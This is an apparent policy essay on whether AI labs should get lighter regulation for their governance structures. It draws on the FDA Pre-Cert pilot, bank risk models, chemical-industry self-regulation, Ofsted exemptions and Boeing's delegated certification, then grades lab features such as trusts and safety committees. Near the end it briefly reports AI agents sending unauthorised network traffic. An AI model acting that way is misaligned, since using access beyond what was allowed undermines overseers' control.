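The FDA's company review, called an excellence appraisal, judged companies on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive culture. Each appraisal took three or four days (FDA, 2019). The team included at least one expert each in software, clinical matters, product review, compliance and business operations. Company staff showed how they worked on selected products and supported this with figures. They might trace a defect from the first complaint to the repair.

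FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that a company's performance figures were more informative than its written procedures alone. The best companies could cite product changes they had made because of those figures. An AI regulator could similarly ask a lab for examples of releases that its safety committee had changed, which would be better evidence than the committee's charter.

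During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA moved much of its appraisal work online. Its *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) describes this as a workable alternative to a long visit, although the final report noted that in-person appraisals had gone considerably deeper.

### Testing whether the appraisal was enough

The FDA tested the idea in two ways. In the retrospective test, it took products it had already reviewed and replaced some of the original paperwork with a mock summary of an excellence appraisal. Reviewers generally reported that they could still reach a decision, and in 2019 the FDA treated this as a success.

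The FDA had written the mock summary from its visits to the pilot companies and from public comments, so it did not necessarily describe the company whose product was under review. The test could show that reviewers were willing to decide with less information about a product, but not that a good appraisal predicts a safe product.

The final report was also less positive about the summaries. It concluded that reviewers needed either a plain statement that a company had passed, which they would accept without further questions, or a detailed report they could examine in depth. Summaries that fell in between "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. An AI regulator could have a similar problem if one team judged a lab's governance and sent a two-page summary to another team that reviewed its models.

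In the prospective test, the FDA reviewed new products that companies submitted in the normal way. It also prepared a shorter mock package for each one, based on the appraisal, to compare the two. By 2020 it had found that the information reviewers needed to reach the same result varied, so it was hard to say in advance what a trusted company could leave out. It also had trouble finding figures that showed whether products improved patients' health.

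The companies' data were hard to combine because each company developed software in its own way. The FDA collected 250 performance measures and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. But it had not fixed its criteria before the first appraisals because it wanted to stay flexible, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

### Legal obstacles and evidence

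The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach was impractical without new legislation. Some of the pilot's problems were legal, but others would have remained under any statute.

| Problem | Would a new law solve it? |
|---|---|
| Only nine organisations could take part | Yes |
| The FDA could not require them to supply extra data | Yes |
| The FDA could formally apply the approach only to novel devices, through a procedure called De Novo | Yes |
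| Companies' performance figures were hard to compare | Partly, by requiring a common format |
| Short summaries of appraisals left reviewers with questions | No |
| Appraisals could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of many products | No |

The De Novo procedure caused an unusual difficulty because when the FDA classifies a new kind of device this way, its decision also sets the rules for later, similar devices. Special terms for a trusted company's product would have extended to equivalent products from companies that nobody had appraised. An AI regulator would need the power to give relief to one lab without changing the rules for its rivals.

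The last problem in the table is the most relevant to relief for AI labs. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Those reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. The agency also could not yet identify the low-risk devices for which a company appraisal alone would be enough.

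The FDA still thought that appraisals could shorten product reviews by covering the processes a company uses for all its products. Under a similar approach, an AI lab with a good appraisal might no longer have to resubmit the same description of how it tests and updates its models. It would still have to test each new model for dangerous abilities, and a regulator would check how well the model is protected against theft.

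The pilot did not show whether this kind of relief is safe. Every product went through the ordinary review, so the FDA never saw what an appraised company would do with lighter supervision, and advocates can fairly say that the idea did not get a full trial. But the appraisals did not produce a test the FDA could use, even after five years with willing companies and products far better understood than frontier AI models.

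### Inspections and removal compared

| Programme | What officials inspect | How often | What can lead to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TPAT | Supply-chain security | A visit after certification, then at least every four years | Inadequate security or false information |
| Authorised economic operator | Legal record, accounts and finances, plus competence or security | Before approval, then monitoring with no fixed interval | Serious or repeated infringements, or failing another criterion |
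| Trust and Check | The trader's own electronic records | Potentially all the time | Customs can revoke the status and flag the trader as high-risk |
| VPP (Star level) | Safety system and injury rates | Before approval, then every three to five years | Failing the requirements; after a death, regional officials decide |
| Pre-Cert | Development processes and performance figures | One appraisal, with continuous monitoring planned | The pilot ended before any company had relief to lose |

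In the three established programmes, a firm usually keeps its relief until an official decides to take it away. Officials can easily put that decision off, as VPP shows. By contrast, charities that stop filing returns with the IRS lose their exemption automatically. An AI regulator could similarly suspend a lab's relief after any serious incident, leaving the lab under the ordinary rules unless officials investigated and decided to restore the relief.

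The gaps between inspections suit businesses that change slowly, such as a warehouse, where good locks this year will probably still be there next year. In the three to five years between reviews of a Star site, a frontier developer could release several generations of models and replace most of its safety staff. It would need scheduled reviews as well as reviews prompted by events, such as the start of a large training run or the departure of a safety chief.

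## Gaming, empty compliance and false reassurance

Regulatory relief can fail because of how a lab qualifies for it, or because the regulator scrutinizes the lab too little afterwards. Gaming means manipulating the entry test so that a lab seems to have a feature it lacks. Empty compliance means meeting the wording of the test without the conduct it was meant to secure. False reassurance means the regulator has unwarranted confidence in a lab and so checks it less often or less closely.

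Suppose a regulator gives relief to any lab whose safety committee can block a release. A lab games the test if it defines "release" so narrowly that most launches never reach the committee. Its compliance is empty if the committee can block any launch but approves them all without reviewing them. The regulator is falsely reassured if the committee did careful work when officials assessed it, but its best members then left and nobody reassessed it, which can happen without the lab misleading anyone.

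The three problems also need different remedies. A tighter definition of "release" would stop the gaming but would not fix a committee that approves everything. Even with a good definition and a diligent committee, a regulator would still need another way to judge how long its assessment will stay true.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. German banks once needed as much capital for a loan to a risky company as for a loan of the same size to a safe one. In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The less likely a bank thought a borrower was to default within a year, the less capital it needed for the loan.

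In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig used German central bank records to test whether those estimates were accurate. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data applied to use models, but these were the largest banks and made about half of the loans. Supervisors had to approve each model, so a bank moved its loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, over several years. During that time, it estimated default risk both for the loans it had moved and for those it hadn't, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for the loans it had moved.

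| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital depended on the bank's estimate | Capital still followed the flat rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Estimates that affected capital were too low in all five years, while those that didn't were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

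To rule out the possibility that the banks had moved different kinds of loan first, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower.

Banks underestimated default risk most on the loans where a low estimate saved them the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated default rate saves more capital on a safe loan than on a risky one. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. Banks short of capital also gave lower estimates than stronger banks did for the same company. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7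 billion, or 76%.

Behn and colleagues did not accuse the banks of outright fraud. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved, and the bias was worse in loans they made after the reform, possibly because staff stopped recording unfavourable impressions of new borrowers, such as doubts about a company's managers. The models had been good enough to win approval and still ranked borrowers slightly better than the unapproved ones did, but their estimates became less accurate because capital requirements now depended on them.

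A lab that writes its own charter has similar discretion. If regulatory relief depended on a rule like OpenAI's, which allows only the mission to be considered on safety questions, a lab would have reason to write the rule broadly but apply it narrowly. Managers could do this without lying by treating doubtful cases as business decisions rather than safety questions, and the charter would look just as strict.

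This kind of gaming would be harder to prove than the banks' was. The German study could compare the banks' estimates with defaults in about 238,000 loan records, but a charter contains no numerical prediction, and there have been few AI disasters to test one against. It might be easier to prevent, though, because a charter is short enough for a regulator to write the key definitions itself, whereas many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

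In the table, banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer, so their rates reflected risks that their reports left out. As another check, an AI regulator could compare a lab's account of its safeguards with what the lab tells its investors, insurers and board about the same risks.

### Compliance that changes nothing

In many areas of American law, from pollution to employment discrimination, a company faces less liability for an employee's misconduct if it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that firms can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, while courts struggle to tell whether the programme works. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set one up, keep breaking the law and pay a smaller penalty if caught.

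The rule is also expensive for honest companies, which have to buy whatever programme has become standard, because courts will otherwise treat them harshly after a first offence. Krawiec added that lawyers and consultants, who sell these programmes, help to shape what counts as effective.

She accepted that most managers probably want to prevent violations. Her case rested on the lack of good evidence that compliance programmes reduce misconduct, and on some evidence that they don't. The later research on banks found that those with stronger risk managers made fewer bad loans, which suggests that internal controls can sometimes work better than she allowed. But her point about copying applies to AI labs whether or not the best programmes work. If a careless lab can set up a safety committee as easily as a careful one can, having a committee doesn't signal that a lab is careful.

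### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans' trust in chemical companies fell. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

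Members assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme worked, using official emissions data for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Member companies were dirtier than their peers when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members.

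The finding that members improved more slowly is fragile. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, though that test had little statistical power because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study gives good reason to doubt that membership helped but only weak evidence that it did harm.

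Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. A regulator who looked only at that total could easily have credited Responsible Care and rewarded its members, even though companies outside the programme were improving at least as fast.

King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial evaluation, often by third parties. Responsible Care began requiring outside certification in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable average effect on emissions across 821 plants. A companion study of 1,136 plants, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic), found no statistically significant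 average effect on accidents. Paying an auditor to confirm that a lab has the right procedures may therefore add little if nothing happens to labs that perform badly.

American nuclear operators had a stronger arrangement. Their industry body inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that the threat of being reported to the regulator helps explain why nuclear self-regulation had a better reputation. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, which may explain part of the difference.

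In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested the role of enforcement at American industrial plants covered by federal clean-air law. Plants that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the plants had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises.

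The finding about close supervision fits Ayres and Braithwaite's view that inspections strengthen the people inside a firm who want to comply. It is a reason to excuse firms from duplicate paperwork rather than from inspections. The finding about poor compliers is a reason not to expect much from a careless lab that adopts a trust or committee to win relief.

### Who earns credit at sentencing

Since 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines have offered a lower fine to convicted organisations that had an effective compliance and ethics programme. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a report for the US Sentencing Commission, shows that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced in federal courts over 30 years earned the reduction. It is fairer to count only the 2,421 organisations whose fines courts set under the guidelines, since most environmental cases,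 for instance, fall outside them. About one in 220 of those organisations earned the reduction. It was also rare in fiscal year 2025, when one of 36 organisations qualified, according to the Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.

These figures cover only convicted organisations, so they don't show that almost all compliance programmes are empty. Nearly 90% of the convicted organisations had no programme at all, and about 70% had fewer than 50 employees. Companies with good programmes may commit fewer crimes or discover them sooner. They may also avoid conviction, because since 1999 prosecutors have considered a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it. The Commission does not count agreements in which prosecutors drop or postpone charges in return for reforms.

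Those agreements do not prove that a company's programme is good either, since the company may have won leniency because it had better lawyers. They go mostly to bigger companies, and 15% of those with large corporations involve repeat offenders, according to Public Citizen's *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low*, a report by an advocacy group that favours tougher enforcement.

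Grilli and colleagues suggested that not having a programme may contribute to prosecution. Testing this would require knowing how many similar organisations that were never prosecuted had one. If only 10% of small firms have a programme, the convicted firms look much like other small firms.

In seven of the 11 successful organisations' cases, the court also raised the culpability score because people in authority had taken part in the crime or tolerated it. None of the 11 had reported its offence to the authorities. A programme can therefore satisfy a judge even when managers ignore it. An AI regulator would have a harder task than a judge, who already knows that a crime has happened, because it would have to assess a lab's controls before anything had gone wrong.

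The Justice Department's Criminal Division has a separate policy that depends more on conduct. It declines to prosecute companies that report and remedy their own misconduct and cooperate fully, unless the offence was especially serious. The department reported five such decisions in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. An AI regulator could similarly give companies more credit for disclosing a failure than for having a committee meant to prevent one.

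### Schools that nobody inspected

In 2012 the government exempted primary and secondary schools in England from routine inspection if Ofsted, the school inspectorate, had given them its top grade, outstanding. The aim was to reduce the burden on those schools. Ofsted could still visit if complaints, exam results or other data raised concerns. When the exemption ended in 2020, 43% of the 3,400 exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection.

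Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports that when inspectors returned to 371 outstanding schools for graded inspections in 2021/22, only 17% kept that grade. Another 62% were graded good, and 21% fell into the two lowest grades. The chief inspector, Amanda Spielman, concluded that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better", as quoted in Whittaker's *Four in five ‘outstanding’ schools lose top Ofsted grade* in the trade newspaper Schools Week.

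The figures do not show that the exemption made schools worse. Ofsted began with the schools that had gone longest without inspection, more than 13 years on average. It had also changed its inspection framework in 2019 and made the top grade harder to get, so some schools might have lost the grade without getting worse. About a fifth of all exempt schools had last been graded in a lighter type of inspection. The pandemic had also disrupted teaching. No comparable group of outstanding schools had stayed under routine inspection, so nobody can separate the effect of the exemption from these other factors.

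Later results were better, but most of the formerly exempt schools inspected still lost their outstanding grade. According to Whittaker's *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*, 40% kept it in the last year before Ofsted dropped its headline grades. The schools inspected that year had generally not waited as long for an inspection. Ofsted had also held events to explain the new framework, and some school leaders and researchers thought inspectors had become more reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's death.

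Comparing the formerly exempt schools with all schools is more useful for judging regulatory relief. Of the formerly exempt secondaries inspected in 2021/22, 21% were in the bottom two grades, against 20% of all secondaries at their latest inspection. For primaries, the figures were 21% and 10%. Ofsted cautioned that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because the exempt schools it inspected that year had gone unusually long without a visit. But for the schools that had waited longest, the old grade seems to have been a poor guide to whether a school was now weak.

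Ofsted had assessed these schools' data for risk many times without finding enough concern to justify a visit. An AI regulator that monitored exempt labs through incident reports could miss a decline in the same way, especially if the labs wrote the reports. Supporters of the exemption can point out that only 3% of the schools had ineffective arrangements for keeping children safe, so most of the downgrades were about teaching and leadership.

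Schools also kept the exemption when their legal form changed. Many left local authority control during those years and became academies, which are legally new schools but inherited the exemption from the schools they replaced. If AI regulators copied that rule, a lab could reorganise its ownership and keep relief it had earned under its old structure.

### Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it lacks the staff to check everything, so it authorises some manufacturers to do part of the work. At Boeing, employees in a special unit review designs on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll. The arrangement resembles a lab's internal safety body with official powers, and it saves the regulator a lot of work.

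Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Like Monitor when it approved Mid Staffordshire, the FAA relied on work whose weaknesses it did not know about.

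The case also involves the other two failures. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, which affected what airlines told their own pilots. The special unit's formal role did not guarantee its independence. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of the unit's members who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

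Delegation was one of several causes of the crashes, and one aircraft is not enough evidence to call it a bad policy. American airlines had one of their safest decades while the FAA delegated much of its certification work. The strongest evidence of false reassurance comes from the months between the crashes. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

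In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing certify that each new MAX was fit to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. After a panel blew off a MAX in mid-air in January 2024, the FAA limited production and sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories.

In September 2025 the FAA gave part of this authority back, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production. Earlier that month it had proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, alleging among other things that an employee had pressed a member of the special unit to approve a MAX that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule.

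### Random checks, expiry dates and incident triggers

Random checks would help an AI regulator because, as Ofsted found, data that officials use to pick targets can miss a decline. As there are only a handful of labs, the regulator would do better to sample decisions at random than to sample labs. Suppose a lab makes 40 safety decisions a year and handles four badly. If officials examine five at random, they have a 43% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones, and if they examine ten, the chance rises to 70%. If the lab has to keep records of every decision, it cannot prepare only the ones it wants officials to see.

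If relief expires on a set date, the lab must show again that it qualifies, so relief does not continue merely because officials are busy. Three years would be a long term in an industry that changes as quickly as AI. Relief should also lapse when a lab changes its ownership, its charter or the membership of the body that justified the relief. This would inconvenience a lab that replaced one good trustee with another, but a short review could deal with such cases.

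Incident triggers should work automatically, to avoid delays like those of the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank. But a lab may hide incidents if reporting one means losing regulatory relief. A regulator could reduce that temptation by restoring relief sooner to labs that report their own incidents, and much later to labs whose incidents are revealed by a victim or a journalist.

After a suspension, a regulator could restore relief by taking turns with the company at the same work, as the FAA did in alternate weeks. Officials can then compare how many faults each of them finds, much as the German study compared loans under two sets of rules. An AI regulator could review every second model update itself and leave the others to the lab's safety committee. If the committee kept approving updates with the kinds of faults that officials caught in their own reviews, the regulator would have grounds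 to resume reviewing every update.

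## Which structural features can be verified

Expiry dates and random checks limit the harm from a poor entry test, but a regulator still has to decide which features the test should cover. Experience with charities, hospitals, banks and trusted traders suggests five criteria for judging any structural feature.

1. An outsider can observe it without taking the lab's word for it.
2. It is costly to fake, so a careless lab would have to give up something it values.
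3. Undoing it is slow and visible, which gives officials time to respond.
4. It bears on actual safety decisions, such as whether to release a model.
5. Its failure leaves evidence that would justify revocation.

The grades below apply to a regulator that can demand documents from a lab but has not yet examined how the lab makes decisions. A grade of "Partly" means the answer depends on the exact terms or on how people use them.

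| Feature | Observable | Costly to fake | Slow and visible to undo | Bears on safety decisions | Failure leaves evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC status | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Purpose clause | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Profit cap | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Trust's power to elect directors | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Trustees' financial disinterest | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
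| Strict limits on overriding the trust | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Safety committee able to stop a release | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Protected whistleblowing | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Outside evaluators with standing access | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

No feature passes all five tests. A committee's power to stop a release is the only feature that bears directly on safety decisions, and it is among the easiest to fake.

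### Legal status, purpose and profit caps

Anyone can confirm that a company is a public benefit corporation by looking up its charter. But the status barely constrains a careless lab, because its directors can weigh the public benefit and still choose profit. Outsiders have almost no evidence to distinguish a board that did this from one that never considered the public benefit.

A Delaware company leaves PBC status by amending its charter. The board proposes the amendment, and shareholders holding a majority of the votes must approve it. Until 2020 the law required two-thirds. A company can set a higher threshold in its own charter, so a regulator has to read the charter as well as the statute.

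At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would meet Delaware's ordinary requirement for dropping public benefit corporation (PBC) status. But the board would have to propose the change first, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board. Unless the charter sets a stricter requirement, the trust protects Anthropic's PBC status better than the PBC statute does.

Outsiders can easily miss a change in a company's legal status. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, describes how this happened with xAI. The company incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary business in March 2023 and a month later became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. In May 2024 it amended its charter again to end that status, but did not announce the change. From November 2024 to as late as May 2025, xAI still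 described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The change became widely known only in August 2025.

An official could have learned from xAI's charter in June 2024 whether the company was still a benefit corporation, but could have been misled by its court papers a year later. A regulator should therefore check the charter and require companies to give notice before changing it. Nevada also requires benefit corporations to produce annual benefit reports, so a missing report could have prompted someone to check xAI's status.

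A purpose clause is just as easy to confirm and adopt. It can matter more if its wording is strict, as with OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. But directors can break such a rule by treating a safety question as an ordinary business matter, which leaves little evidence.

OpenAI must warn Delaware's attorney general of governance changes, which makes its rule harder to undo than an ordinary purpose clause, but the state could still agree to a change. A critic told Fortune in June 2026 that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

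Profit caps are costly to fake, because investors who accept one give up possible gains, but they are harder to observe. For example, the Future of Life Institute found the size of OpenAI's cap opaque, although the limit for the first investors was known. After OpenAI announced its first plan, it took about ten months to remove the cap, partly because the attorneys general had authority over the nonprofit's assets. Without a charity involved, a lab and its investors could privately agree to drop a cap.

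Payments above a cap would appear in the accounts, so there would be good evidence of a breach. But a breach would not show that the lab had become less safe, because a cap can turn investors against a safety feature as well as in favour of one, as Weiss's example of the two investors showed.

### A trust's power over the board

A trust that elects directors takes board seats away from founders and investors, so they give up more control than they would by adopting PBC status. Founders can regain some of that control by choosing agreeable trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calling the LTBT "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He pointed out that Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or cast doubt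 on the trustees' independence.

The trust affects safety decisions only through the directors it chooses. Outsiders can easily see some failures; they knew, for example, that one of the LTBT's board seats had been empty since May 2026. They would find it much harder to tell whether trustees had stopped asking directors difficult questions.

How long a trust's power lasts depends on who can override it. Under the terms that Morley and colleagues described, a supermajority of stockholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The trustees could also agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board.

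While the trust's full terms were private, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. On 7 October 2026, loops was still calling on the company to publish the trust agreement.

The trust agreement is now public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus on 26 October, along with the founders' agreement, the charter documents, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. A regulator can therefore read the rules for overriding the trust in the documents themselves, rather than rely on Anthropic's summary or commentators' guesses.

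Published terms can still be weak. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Rijo also reports that employees lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor. Someone who left Anthropic for a rival over a safety dispute would therefore lose any say in whether to override the trust.

Strict limits on such overrides do well on the first three tests. Officials can read them, and they take power from whoever would otherwise hold it. Loosening them requires a formal amendment, which a listed company would have to disclose. But they protect the people who oversee safety decisions without improving the decisions. A private threat to hold a vote to override the trust may also leave no record, unlike the vote itself.

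Financial disinterest is harder to confirm because it depends on trustees' private finances. A regulator could require yearly declarations and check them against share registers and tax records. A false declaration would be strong grounds for revocation, but a trustee could acquire an interest unnoticed between declarations. The declarations should also cover donations to organisations that trustees run, since a trustee with no shares might still depend on the founders for funding.

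Some informal control is also hidden from the public. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and that Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract. A lab about to miss such a target would have a reason to hurry a release. Securities rules allow a company to withhold terms it treats as private and immaterial to investors, but an AI regulator could demand the full text as a condition of lighter regulation.

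### Authority to stop a release

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can overrule a decision to release it.

It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board.

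Written authority to stop a release is easy to fake, because a lab can grant a committee powers it never expects the committee to use. A lab might also dissolve the committee at a single board meeting, unless it has agreed to keep it, as OpenAI did with the attorneys general. Officials would have to see what happened when a committee disagreed with management to know whether its power is real.

A committee's refusal to approve a model is the clearest evidence that it can block a release, provided that management wanted to release the model. Otherwise, a lab could let its committee reject a model the lab had already decided to abandon. Officials could check launch plans and customer contracts from before the refusal to see whether the lab had expected to release the model.

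Delays are harder to interpret because many have nothing to do with safety. For a delay to count as evidence, the record should show the original release date, the problem someone raised, and what the lab changed before releasing the model. If a lab waited three weeks and released the same model with the same safeguards, it might have waited only because its servers were not ready.

Records of overruled advice would prove that someone objected and that the person in charge knew, though not that the objection was right. A good lab will sometimes reject bad advice, but a lab that has released many models without recording any overruled objections either accepts every objection or, more probably, discourages people from making or recording them.

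OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023 does not count as a safety refusal. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

A short period without refusals says little about whether a committee is diligent. Suppose a diligent committee would stop 5% of releases on average, and the lab proposes ten releases a year. There is a 60% chance that the committee stops none in the first year, and still a 13% chance that it has stopped none after 40 releases. A regulator that waited for a refusal before granting relief might wait for years, and might tempt a lab to stage one.

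### Keeping a record before the decision

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a way to collect such evidence. Before acting on an important decision, a lab would record who supplied the evidence for it, who made it, who challenged it and what they said, and whether the lab could still stop or reverse it. The lab would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary that named the decision-maker but not those who objected.

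The proposal also covers choices made before a release, because they can make the release hard to stop. A lab would record which training environments it filtered, which tests it ran and which incidents it classed as minor. It would publish who holds each power to stop its work, when they received it, and whether anyone has used it or tested it in front of independent observers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, and consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative. Suppose two labs each make 40 decisions. At the first, staff challenge 12 decisions, managers change five as a result, and nobody stops a release. At the second, staff challenge one decision, and the committee stops it. The second lab has more stops, but the first has given officials more evidence that objections affect what it does.

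A lab that logs an objection after a release can falsely claim to have considered it beforehand. Sending each log entry to the regulator before the decision takes effect would make this difficult. Managers might still keep their real discussions out of the record, especially if their lawyers feared that a court would read it. Random interviews with the people involved could reveal some of those gaps.

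A regulator could also test the committee directly. The Treasury's inspector general tested how well the IRS screened charities by submitting applications for five fictitious ones. An AI regulator could similarly give a safety committee a file on a fictitious model with a serious fault in its test results, mixed in with real files. The test would endanger no one, but it would show only whether the committee can spot a problem, not whether it would stand up to a chief executive who wanted to move quickly.

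### Auditors, whistleblowers and outside evaluators

Internal auditors check whether staff follow the company's own procedures. Auditors who report to the board can tell directors things that managers would prefer to leave out. A good audit team costs money and produces awkward findings, but a careless lab could confine it to harmless subjects, or the board could cut the team's budget without anyone outside noticing.

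Audits leave dated findings, and a regulator could revoke relief if serious ones stayed unresolved. Audits can also show people why something they have already seen matters. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

Officials can read a lab's whistleblower policy and the agreements that departing employees sign, but a careless lab can easily copy a good policy. Managers can then quietly undo the protection by passing over someone who complained. Pay and promotion records may contain signs of this, though rarely proof.

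How a lab treats actual critics is better evidence than its policy. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that he stayed at the company. That counts in Anthropic's favor, but a junior employee who complains about a particular release might be less safe than a well-known researcher who expresses a general fear.

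Outside evaluation meets these tests better because evaluators can confirm for themselves what access they have. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would provide this access even if its rivals did not agree to slow down. These promises would become structural features only if a contract or charter made them hard to withdraw.

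Standing access resembles the EU's Trust and Check scheme, in which customs officials can see a trader's electronic records. Such access could have been useful after the break-ins of 2026, when Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, then a fourth. Evaluators with access to those transcripts could repeat the search, and a regulator could use any large difference between their count and the lab's to judge how far to trust the lab's own reports.

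A lab could still choose friendly evaluators or keep them away from its most sensitive projects. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that evaluators are truly independent only if they neither take the lab's money nor answer to it, even when they work in its building. They add that, at most labs, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Evaluators would know at once if a lab ended their access, but officials would learn of it promptly only if the evaluators' contracts allowed them to report it.

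### Scoring labs from published documents

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index includes corporate structure as an indicator and describes the legal form and unusual control rights of eight companies. Its entry on Anthropic relies entirely on the company's own announcements. The entry on OpenAI cites journalists and critics of the company's restructuring but also relies heavily on company pages. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the indicator records little more than that they are for-profit companies.

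The entry on xAI is more valuable because LASST, a legal advocacy group, found that the company's claims in court conflicted with its charter. The indicator can therefore help a regulator decide which documents to check, but it is a poor substitute for checking them. The indicator also goes out of date. The Anthropic entry has not changed since summer 2025 and predates the founders' special share.

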